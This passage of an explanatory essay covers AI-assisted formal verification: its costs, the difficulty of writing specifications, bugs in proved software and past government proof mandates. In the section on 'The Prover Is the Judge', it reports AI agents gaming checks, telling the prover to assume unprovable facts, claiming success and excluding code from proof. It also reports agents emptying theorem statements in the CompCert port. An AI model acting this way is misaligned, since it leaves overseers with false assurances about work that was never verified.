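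Claude patched the bugs it found and proved the new versions. Those proofs help only people who run the patched libraries, so the benefit depends on maintainers accepting the patches and users installing them. Claude failed to prove some of its targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

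"123 libraries proved safe" would overstate the result, because the theorems cover only the functions that each test calls, in the way the test calls them. The stream reader in the first section had a proof of the same kind, but it still read past the end of its data when a program used it differently. The theorems also don't require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy them as long as it didn't crash.

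The proofs assume a single-threaded program, with all its library code built into one file, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on Arm or x86-64 processors, often inside multithreaded programs. A compiler produces different machine code for those processors, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to the copy on an ordinary phone or laptop.

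Much of the saving came from the choice of property. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and other people had already written tests that show how to call each one, so Claude could produce 239 specifications without anyone working out what the 123 libraries are supposed to do. The seL4 proof established the much stronger property that the kernel does what its specification requires.

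### Signal's encryption library

Google DeepMind attempted something closer to that in November 2026. Its researchers used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify part of libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's encryption protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the work took four weeks and would historically have taken expert teams years.

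Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how researchers and AI agents produced the proof. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, including specification writers and proof workers. Agents then wrote Lean definitions of how an Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory behave, and how Linux runs a program. People and agents drafted the specifications for Signal's cryptography together. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the compiled program, so no one has to trust the compiler.

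The security properties are much harder to state than "does not crash". Suppose an attacker copies all the encryption keys on a phone at noon. Signal should protect the keys to messages from before noon, because it changes keys constantly and nobody can calculate the old ones from the new ones. It should also protect later messages once the two phones have exchanged fresh key material, provided the attacker no longer has access to the phone. If the specification didn't require the attacker to have lost access, the theorem would be false, because the attacker could copy the new keys too. If it assumed an attacker who can do very little, the theorem might be true but would reassure few users.

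According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs rely on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but nearly three times the length of the seL4 kernel. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic functions work as described. Microsoft's SymCrypt proofs deal with such functions, though in a different library.

The researchers tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, it proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is more convincing than a failure to find a proof of security, which could mean that the agents hadn't searched hard enough. They found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified.

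UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work sped up the project. It also reports that Google did not disclose the cost. The cost cannot be inferred from the four weeks alone, since that time could involve a handful of agents or many thousands.

### How much cheaper is it?

The best evidence on working time comes from a smaller project, the verification of the borrow checker for Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets on a blockchain. The borrow checker enforces rules on sharing data that resemble Rust's. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers reported that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had verified it with Claude's help. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months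 without AI.

Claude repaired broken proofs, handled routine cases and applied the same pattern to similar ones. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. For example, it took two days to work out how to reason about one function calling another.

The table compares this with other projects, including a mathematical one. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates how long people would have needed to translate OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow into Lean.

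| Project | Without AI | With AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker | 5 to 6 months (estimate) | 27 working days | Lean |
| SymCrypt | about 6 months for one layer of an algorithm | about a week for a whole algorithm, then a few days of review | Ho and colleagues |
| Part of Signal's library | "years" (estimate) | 4 weeks | ETV Bharat |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 132,800 person-hours (estimate) | 17 hours | Cook |

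Only the SymCrypt team has used both methods, and it used them on different tasks. Cook's figures suggest a saving of nearly 8,000 times, but they compare hours of human work with elapsed hours and leave out the cost of the computers. They also depend on the assumption that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook.

The Move project saved less effort, cutting it by a factor of about four or five. The same reduction would bring the straight-line estimate for Linux down to between 21,000 and 25,000 person-years, which would still take 500 specialists more than 40 years.

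Other projects have needed far less expert help. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an AI model that could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as its "project manager" throughout. The expert who moved the CompCert compiler to Lean in 2026 still managed the work but gave little technical help. Wang and colleagues classify 88.8% of the expert's messages as about workflow and coordination. If more projects go this way, the few hundred people who can write proofs by hand will no longer limit how much software the world can verify.

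### What is still expensive

In September 2026, Claude also wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for the project, says the proof took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. A mathematician can check in a few minutes that it is stated correctly in Lean. The Signal proof is half as long, but a reader has to start with 26,000 lines to learn what it establishes.

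At a careful 100 lines an hour, one person would need about six and a half weeks to read them, longer than the whole project took. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck.

This limits how much more work AI can save. Suppose specification and review made up a tenth of the work on an old project. If the proofs took no work at all, that tenth would remain, and better AI provers could not reduce it. For Linux, a tenth of the straight-line estimate is about 10,000 person-years. AI can help with specifications too, but a proof checker can't verify that they are right.

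Anthropic's December 2026 study of bug-finding with informal proofs gives some idea of how much a good specification helps. In one test, according to Help Net Security, the researchers used Claude Mythos 5 to apply the method to old versions of four programs containing 21 known bugs. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself what rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of specifications, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, and naming it told the model where to look, whereas someone writing a specification for new software doesn't know which rules its bugs will break.

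Writing specifications can also save money by exposing mistakes early. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, began verifying one of its designs when it had a written description but no code. The company says in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it found the first bug within a few weeks, while modelling the design and proving a property of it in Rocq.

Models of the machine need the same careful review, but engineers can reuse them. Once someone has a good model of an Arm processor, every later proof for that processor can start from it. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects used different processors and proof assistants, so neither could directly reuse the other's model.

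Even a very large collection of proofs is easy to store. At 50 characters a line, Anthropic's 180 million lines would take up about 9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Checking them is also manageable for an organisation with large computers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long. The day after it was announced, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it. At that speed, ten machines could probably check a collection the size of Anthropic's in about a day.

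Proofs of this size are harder to use with proof-carrying code, because each computer is supposed to check the proof of any program it receives. A phone would have to check 750,000 lines for one entry point, and again after each update, which would take a long time unless the proofs were much shorter. A central laboratory could check each proof once and sign the program, but phones would then have to trust the laboratory and its keys, which is close to the code signing they already use.

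### Forecasts of cheap verification

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. A specialist still had to guide the AI at the time, but Kleppmann could easily imagine the process becoming fully automatic "in the next few years". Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, Kleppmann argued, because a checker rejects invalid proofs and the models can try again. Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications.

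A year later, the technical part of this forecast looks accurate. AI agents now write nearly all of the proof in large projects, and the DeepMind researchers describe the same shift to specifications. But verification is not yet mainstream. Its successes are still mostly in libraries, compilers and cryptography, and the biggest came from AI companies with their own models and plenty of computing power.

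Kleppmann suspected that culture would soon limit verification more than technology would. That may already be true for a cryptographic library, but verifying an operating system that runs on many processor cores and has thousands of drivers still poses large technical problems.

Companies expect proofs to keep getting cheaper. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups such as &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence want to cut verification time from years to hours or days. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, says the methods behind AI's recent successes in mathematics can also verify software. Metz points out that training AI to do this is much harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first define how each program should behave. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of existing proofs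 to make verifying critical components much cheaper.

Kleppmann also imagined AI agents translating between ordinary language and formal specifications, and thought the risk of losing something in translation was manageable. In the CompCert port, agents removed the content from more than a thousand theorem statements, so the risk now looks manageable only for projects that review every statement.

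## Can the safety property be written down, and what does a proof leave out?

Proofs that are easy to produce are only useful if somebody can say what to prove. DeepMind's researchers found that specifications took most of their effort on Signal, even though Signal's designers had already described what their protocol was for. Some properties can be stated in one sentence that applies to every program, but there are others that nobody knows how to write down.

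### From "does not crash" to "harms nobody"

The table lists six properties in rough order, starting with the easiest to specify.

| Property | What someone has to write down | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | the program exits normally on every input | very little, since the same statement fits every program |
| Memory safety | which memory each part of the program may use | code that goes around the language's own rules |
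| Isolation between programs | which program may read or change what | choosing the permissions |
| Correct cryptography | the published algorithm, and what an attacker can do | thousands of lines that experts must review |
| Correct business behaviour | what the organisation wants in every case | people disagree, or have never considered the case |
| No harm to people | how the system's actions affect people | nobody has a good enough model |

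Isolation can be surprisingly easy to state. A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that you may not know how to specify Linux, but you can specify a sandbox, a closed area in which untrusted programs run:

*For every program p in the sandbox, every input x and every file f outside the sandbox, no step that p takes while running on x changes f.*

This covers programs that nobody has written yet, including hostile ones. It doesn't stop a program from reading a file outside the sandbox and sending it to a stranger; preventing that requires another sentence.

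Business software is harder to specify because ordinary requests are ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Only the user can say whether the result should be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software has no coherent specification. When Galois asks clients for a specification of the system they want verified, it may get two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. It spent several years trying to specify the PDF format, which has an official standard. But PDF readers also try to open faulty files, because users blame the reader if a file won't open, and each reader repairs the faults differently. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. Its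 final specification neither matched what existing readers do nor settled what they should do.

At the bottom of the table, consider the DNA synthesiser in Tegmark and Omohundro's example. One might try:

*For every DNA sequence s that the machine produces and every person h, s does not harm h.*

The attempt to write down the safety property fails because it requires a definition of "harm". That definition would need a model that predicts what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells.

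A narrower rule would have the machine refuse any sequence that contains a long stretch of DNA from a listed pathogen, and engineers could prove that its software always does so. But the terrorists in the example use AI to design a new virus, which might not match anything on the list. The machine could instead accept only sequences on an approved list, which would be much safer but would stop a lot of legitimate research.

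### Checking a specification

A specification can be too weak, so that bad programs pass, or too strong, so that good programs fail. Lahiri describes one for a function that finds the items two lists have in common:

    every item in the result appears in both lists
    no item appears twice in the result

Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first line should also require every item that appears in both lists to be in the result. Researchers found the gap with an automated method that changes correct outputs into wrong ones and checks whether the specification rejects them.

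AI systems make similar mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write specifications for 581 problems from a programming-competition website. The researchers ran the specifications on the site's tests, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and the other leading models got between 51% and 58%. An AI judge used in place of the tests missed 26% of the failures.

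They illustrate the errors with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. One faulty specification accepts any position that holds a 20. Another requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects this list.

Newer models will probably score higher. But competition problems come with a complete description and many tests, while a company's payroll system may have neither.

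A failed proof sometimes reveals a mistake in the specification. *KVerus* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly failed to prove a property of an operating system's locking code. The specification lacked two necessary conditions, which a human expert then added. When a specification requires too little, the proof succeeds, so there is no such warning.

Companies also have a reason to write weak specifications. If existing code violates a new specification, they can either fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that weakening the specification is hard to spot because it looks like engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

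### Bugs in proved software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers work together, for instance by keeping copies of the same data. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols that coordinate the servers, although programmers often get such protocols wrong.

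Eleven of the bugs involved the layer that connects the proved code to the network and disk. One server's code relied on receiving each client message all at once, and crashed if it received only part. The same system erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Three more bugs were in the verification tools.

The other two were in specifications. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that receives "add $100" twice should act on it once. The IronFleet system handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and had not meant the specification to cover it. Deliberately breaking the code is an easy way to test any specification.

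AI agents have since produced defects of the same kind. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote nearly all of 77,700 lines of security software, mostly in SPARK. The prover proved all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but the software still had bugs.

One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed the official tests for that size, but the tests for larger sizes exposed the mistake.

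Another was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each side calculates its encryption keys by combining four values, and the agent swapped two of them:

    standard:  hash(K, H, X, session id)
    agent:     hash(K, X, H, session id)

When Philipp's software tried to connect to OpenSSH, the usual SSH program, the opening handshake still worked because it depends only on H. The first encrypted message then failed.

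For both pieces of code, the agents had proved only that no run-time errors, such as overflows, could occur, not that the results were right. Checking the code against a specification copied from the SSH standard should have caught the swapped values. Microsoft's engineers copy specifications from standards in this way for SymCrypt. A regulator can learn very little from "49,280 conditions proved" without the list of conditions.

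The agents also tried to avoid the proofs. One agent told the prover to assume facts that it could not prove, and reported success. Philipp banned this, and later found that an agent had instead excluded code from proof in many places. Philipp could not ban that outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be outside the proof.

Bugs that a proof doesn't cover can reach users. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries advertised as formally verified, nine of them in code without proofs. One made some Signal messages impossible to decrypt. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* agrees that bugs keep appearing in unproved code around its libraries, but says that large verified parts have remained free of bugs. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic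 Software, disputes the extent of that claim. It raises the count to 16 and includes wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which are assumptions that make false statements provable.

A universal mandate would require proofs for the connecting code too, which should prevent many of these bugs. The remaining risk would be in the specifications and in the software's interactions with hardware and people.

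### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply a complete set of rules for proving things about the world. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson also argues that a prover would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Google scientists needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

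Dickson therefore expects estimates instead of guarantees, at least in the near term. Engineers formally verified some of the landing software for NASA's Perseverance rover. But according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

Omohundro accepts most of the specific points but draws a different conclusion. Omohundro says the aim is to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That means software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak signals. Engineers would design these systems to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify existing ones.

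On physics, Omohundro replies that the known laws cover everything that happens at everyday energies, and that proofs don't always need a detailed simulation. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring never changes, so if the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, the weight can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. This proof holds for all time without calculating the weight's motion, but it assumes that the spring doesn't break and that nobody pushes the weight.

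This reply mostly fails to answer Dickson, because knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't give anyone a usable model of a virus in a human body. But Dickson's point about data mostly doesn't apply to what Omohundro wants to prove. A proof that a lock's control software opens it only for the right key covers every possible input, so it needs no data about who is standing outside.

Dickson and Omohundro disagree directly about the DNA synthesiser, and Dickson has the better argument unless the rule is as narrow as a list of pathogens. They also disagree about whether a buyer can tell that a machine matches its proof. Dickson thinks this would take continuous inspection, while Omohundro relies on tamper-detecting hardware, whose limits the section on chips describes. Omohundro's list of aims also includes social systems that resist manipulation, an aim that belongs at the bottom of the table.

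Engineers can prove that a program resists attack, but another participant in the debate points out that, even for ordinary software, it is much harder to prove that the program never attacks anything else. A series of normal-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact. If those systems were also proven to resist attack, such requests could no longer exploit their bugs, which is one of the better arguments for replacing the world's computing infrastructure.

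The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* would rather work directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Writing a safety specification already requires this. The proof then adds a guarantee covering the threats on the list.

### Old software whose purpose nobody recorded

Age alone doesn't make software impossible to verify. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system that was not designed for verification, in 102 days. The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the Sail model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on. But xv6 has only 6,657 lines, and what a teaching system should do is well understood.

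*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls recovering specifications an enormous problem for most old software. Decades of decisions are scattered across emails, bug reports and social-media posts. An AI agent that rewrites an old program may never see them, and the people who run the program may not know what it is for.

AI can recover some of this. InfoQ (2025) describes a two-week trial in which a team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse a small part of an enormous old system and produce a description that experts could check. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) tests AI-written specifications against recordings of the running system. But recordings of what a program does can't show whether it should do it. For example, if a payroll program has always rounded overtime down, that could be a bug or a term of the union contract.

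Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, replied that recovering old specifications won't matter much in the long term. His example is the control software for one process in a nuclear power plant, written decades ago by engineers whose expertise is now scarce. He argues that AI should redesign the whole plant around a simpler specification, which is to produce electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the old software's requirements.

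The argument depends on the difference between internal and external specifications. Suppose engineers prove that a compiler and a processor together run every program correctly. To connect the two proofs, they need a description of the processor's instructions. This specification is internal because people outside the system don't need to know which number means "add". If the compiler's proof assumes that instruction 7 adds but the processor subtracts, the two proofs won't fit together, and the engineers will discover the mistake.

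In the case of the SSH bug, the messages would have got through if the agents had written the software at both ends of the connection, because both ends would have swapped the same two values. The order mattered because the software had to work with OpenSSH, which already existed. Replacing a larger system at once turns more of these agreements with outside software into agreements between parts of the new system.

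Chlipala is probably right about compilers, file formats and protocols if somebody can replace both sides. The power plant example is less convincing. "Produce electricity safely" is short, but proving it would require a model of people, cooling water and ageing steel. The engineers would have to build a new plant, and although they would no longer have to deal with a poorly documented control program, they would face all the problems Dickson describes with modelling the world.

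### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

Researchers can prove properties of small neural networks, usually by calculating the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. Suppose part of a network takes a number x between 1 and 2, calculates a = 2x and b = x, and outputs a − b. The output equals x, so it never exceeds 2. A prover that tracks only ranges calculates that a is between 2 and 4 and b is between 1 and 2, so the output could be as high as 4 − 1 = 3. If it splits the inputs at 1.5 and treats each half separately, the limit falls to 2.5.

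More splitting gives better limits but soon requires too much computation. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs creates about 10³⁰ cases. Better methods keep track of how a and b are related, but they also work less well as networks grow.

*Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that scaling to large, complex models was a persistent problem. It lists large language models among the subjects for future research. FlashProve works for a large language model, but it proves only which model produced a reply.

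Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to write the specification, and nobody can list the patterns of pixels that show a pedestrian. Researchers often prove instead that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's output. If the network wrongly labels a pedestrian in that image as a shadow, the proof guarantees the same error on slightly altered versions of it.

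A more practical approach is to prove something about the program around the network. If a network recommends insulin doses, a small program that has been proved correct can block any dose above a doctor's limit. This works when someone can describe the dangerous outputs precisely. A program can compare a dose with a number, but no similar test can recognise every piece of text that would help someone build a weapon.

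### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that mathematics makes verified AI impossible. They often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete your files. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program Q eventually finishes. We would write a new program that runs Q and then deletes your files, and run the checker on that. The new program deletes your files if, and only if, Q finishes, so the checker's result would tell us whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

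Rice's theorem applies to what a program does rather than to its text, so it can still be easy to decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but they have too many possible states for that limit to help much.

A mandate needs only a checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs. Such a checker is possible because it may reject safe programs, as the Linux eBPF verifier already does. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as seL4, and Omohundro answers impossibility arguments like this one by proposing to write programs that are easy to verify.

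*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can always tell from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and is therefore no longer general, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

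That conclusion is too strong for this proposal, because a computer could demand a new proof before running each new version. The AI could keep changing as long as it could prove each change safe. It could not be allowed to replace the proof checker, but Tegmark and Omohundro's rule already forbids that. Gumbau Mezquita calls proof-carrying code a sacrifice, and the AI would indeed have to give up any safe improvement that it couldn't prove safe, while a competitor outside the rule could adopt it immediately.

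## What happened when governments required proofs before?

No government has required proofs for all software, but several have asked for proofs, or something close, for systems they bought or licensed. The United States made the largest attempt. In the 1960s its military began to use computers that many people could share, and it wanted to keep secret and unclassified files on the same machine. In 1972 a panel of experts estimated that being unable to do this safely cost $100 million a year, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015).

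### What the Orange Book asked for

In August 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for judging the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A manufacturer could submit a product to a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which evaluated it free of charge and gave it one of seven ratings, from lowest to highest: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 or A1. A C2 system needed ordinary features such as individual log-ins and a record of who did what, while an A1 system needed a formal proof.

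The proof mainly concerned two rules. A program must not read a file classified above its user's clearance, and it must not write to a file classified below that level. Without the second rule, a hostile program that a general ran by mistake could read a top-secret file and copy it into an unclassified one. The manufacturer had to write a formal specification of the operations of the system's security core and use an NSA-approved proof tool to show that the specification satisfied the rules.

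MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, stress that this proof covered the design; nobody had to prove that the code matched it. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that would have required proof of the code. Schafer, the centre's chief scientist at the time, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that the drafters removed A2 because code proof was beyond the state of the art. There were then probably fewer than 200 verification specialists, who could verify between two and six lines of code a day. The seL4 team later managed about two lines a day, so the tools developed over the next 25 years evidently helped people prove harder programs rather than work faster.

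Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called proving a design without proving the code a "travesty of mathematical proof". Experience with Autodin II, a military network, supported their criticism. The programmers departed from the design as they worked, and the team responsible for the formal specification eventually derived it from the code. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended design proofs on practical grounds. Neumann argued that a code proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole product, the manufacturer is selling a version three or four releases later.

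The two rules also did not cover every way to leak a secret. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified program can both open the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing while anyone is reading. The top-secret program can open the file to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0. The other program tries to write to the file and learns the bit from whether the system refuses. By repeating this, the programs can pass the whole secret without breaking either rule. Designers found that they could slow such leaks but could not remove them all without making the computer much slower for everyone.

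Even printing conflicted with the second rule. A program that sends documents to printers has to read top-secret files, and the rule then forbids it to send anything to an unclassified printer. Designers had to exempt the program and show separately that it was trustworthy. Lipner notes that systems were unusable without such exceptions, but that the exceptions weakened the theory behind the proof.

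### Arguments over what the words meant

The Orange Book was less precise than its writers thought. For B3 and above, for example, it required that a file's owner be able to list people who could open the file and people who could not. Schafer points out that the writers never considered what should happen to somebody on both lists, perhaps because an administrator has added that person to a group. Schafer doesn't think anyone ever settled this satisfactorily.

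Manufacturers discovered such gaps during evaluation. An early draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as a likely C2 system, but the evaluators gave it C1. People at the time attributed the lower rating to the lack of a safeguard to keep scraps of deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought that safeguard would slow the system too much. Manufacturers and evaluators also disagreed about whether the rules applied to the people who operated the machine and collected its printouts, and how much design documentation a manufacturer had to produce. The evaluators made the final decision, so although the NSA charged nothing for an evaluation, companies had to pay people to write documents that their own programmers never used.

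### The systems that reached A1

Lipner's figures cover 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of successive versions of the same product. Only four ended in an A1 rating, while 60 ended in C2 or B1.

Honeywell's SCOMP, a small secure computer with about 20,000 lines of trusted software, reached A1 in 1985. The proof tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so engineers did part of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company gave up formal work.

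Work on Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, lasted from 1984 to 1991, including five years of evaluation. Its developers wrote and proved each specification about three times before they found a workable level of detail. Boeing's secure local network and a network processor from Gemini Computers also reached the A1 rating, but none of these products was a computer that an ordinary office would buy.

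Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, tried to build a more general system, a security kernel for its VAX computers. It conceived the kernel in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, and began full trials with customers in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. The trials went well, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990. The developers had been confident of an A1 rating, although they had not finished the main formal specification.

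Lipner, the manager who cancelled it, decided that too few customers would buy it. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. The system didn't support Ethernet, which Digital had left out to save time. US export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have obstructed sales even to NATO allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues thought enough customers would buy it anyway.

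MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle behind these failures. Proof and evaluation took years, so a secure product was expensive and out of date when it went on sale. Government buyers would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and buy something cheaper and newer. Low sales pushed the price of the secure product up further. Banks and other businesses didn't make up for the missing demand, because they worried more about people altering their records than reading them, and had no use for military classifications.

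The government never made A1 compulsory for its computers in general, but a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most large manufacturers then had their standard operating systems evaluated. Evaluations at all levels peaked at 17 in 1994. Companies would meet a requirement that buyers enforced, at least when they could do so by adding features to an existing product.

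Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and reports that by the late 1990s evaluated products resisted attack no better than other products. Hardly any of the evaluated products had a proof, so this is weak evidence about proofs and better evidence against the paperwork that the Orange Book's lower classes required.

### The top level of the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts in the late 1990s. It grades products from EAL1 to EAL7, and only the top levels require formal methods. Partway through 2025, its *Certified Products List* contained 1,786 products. Three had reached EAL7 and two EAL7+, about 0.3% in all. None of the 181 products certified in the United States had an EAL rating. The American scheme had moved to narrow tests of listed features, and in 2014 it announced that broad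 evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

The products with the highest ratings are small. The certificate database sec-certs records an EAL7+ rating for a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT. A data diode lets data through in only one direction, so a secret network can receive files but never send any. The Danish company Arbit Cyber Defence Systems has had its own diode recertified at the same level.

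The most interesting case is a smart card made by Thales. In February 2026 the French cybersecurity agency certified the card's interpreter for small Java programs at EAL7 (ANSSI (2026)). The rest of the platform has a separate certificate at EAL6. Two earlier versions of the interpreter had also received EAL7 (ANSSI (2022); ANSSI (2023)), so Thales has kept a proof up to date as the product changed. CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products* credits tools that apply a general security property to every line of code and automatically generate tens of thousands of small proofs.

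Under the worldwide agreement on recognising certificates, other countries accept this one only at EAL2. In principle, they could run the proof through their own checkers instead of relying on French evaluators. But card makers guard their security methods closely, according to CEA-List, and a foreign government can't check a proof without seeing it. The European Union has dealt with part of the problem by replacing its members' schemes with a common one. The national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*.

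### Britain's Defence Standard 00-55

Britain went further than the United States by requiring formal methods for software that could kill people. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers of safety-critical software to specify it in a formal notation and show, by formal proof or rigorous argument, that each stage of the design followed from the one before. An independent auditor had to check the work.

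Contractors had attacked a 1989 draft, saying that few engineers had the training, the tools were immature, and nobody could apply the rules to existing software. The draft also banned common techniques that are hard to reason about, such as interrupts and floating-point arithmetic. The ministry replaced the bans with a requirement to justify using these techniques, and called the result "interim" partly because it wanted to see how the rules worked.

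The best-documented project under the standard is SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can land safely in the current wind and sea. The British company Praxis wrote it in SPARK. Steve King and colleagues later compared the effort spent on each activity with the faults it found. Proofs about the specification took 2.5% of the effort and found 16% of the faults. Testing the program's individual units took 25% of the effort and found about as many. These figures come from one project, whose engineers were among the most experienced in the world, and earlier stages have the easier faults to find. Still, the figures contradict the contractors' assumption that proof would only add cost.

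A 1997 revision of Standard 00-55 still required formal methods for the most critical software. In the mid-2000s the British Ministry of Defence withdrew the standard and relied on a more general one, 00-56, under which a supplier argues that a system is safe and chooses what evidence to offer. This made it easier to buy commercial and foreign equipment, whose makers followed other rules. Standard 00-55 returned in the 2010s, but it now lets suppliers follow established civil standards and no longer requires proof.

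### What "proved" meant for the VIPER processor

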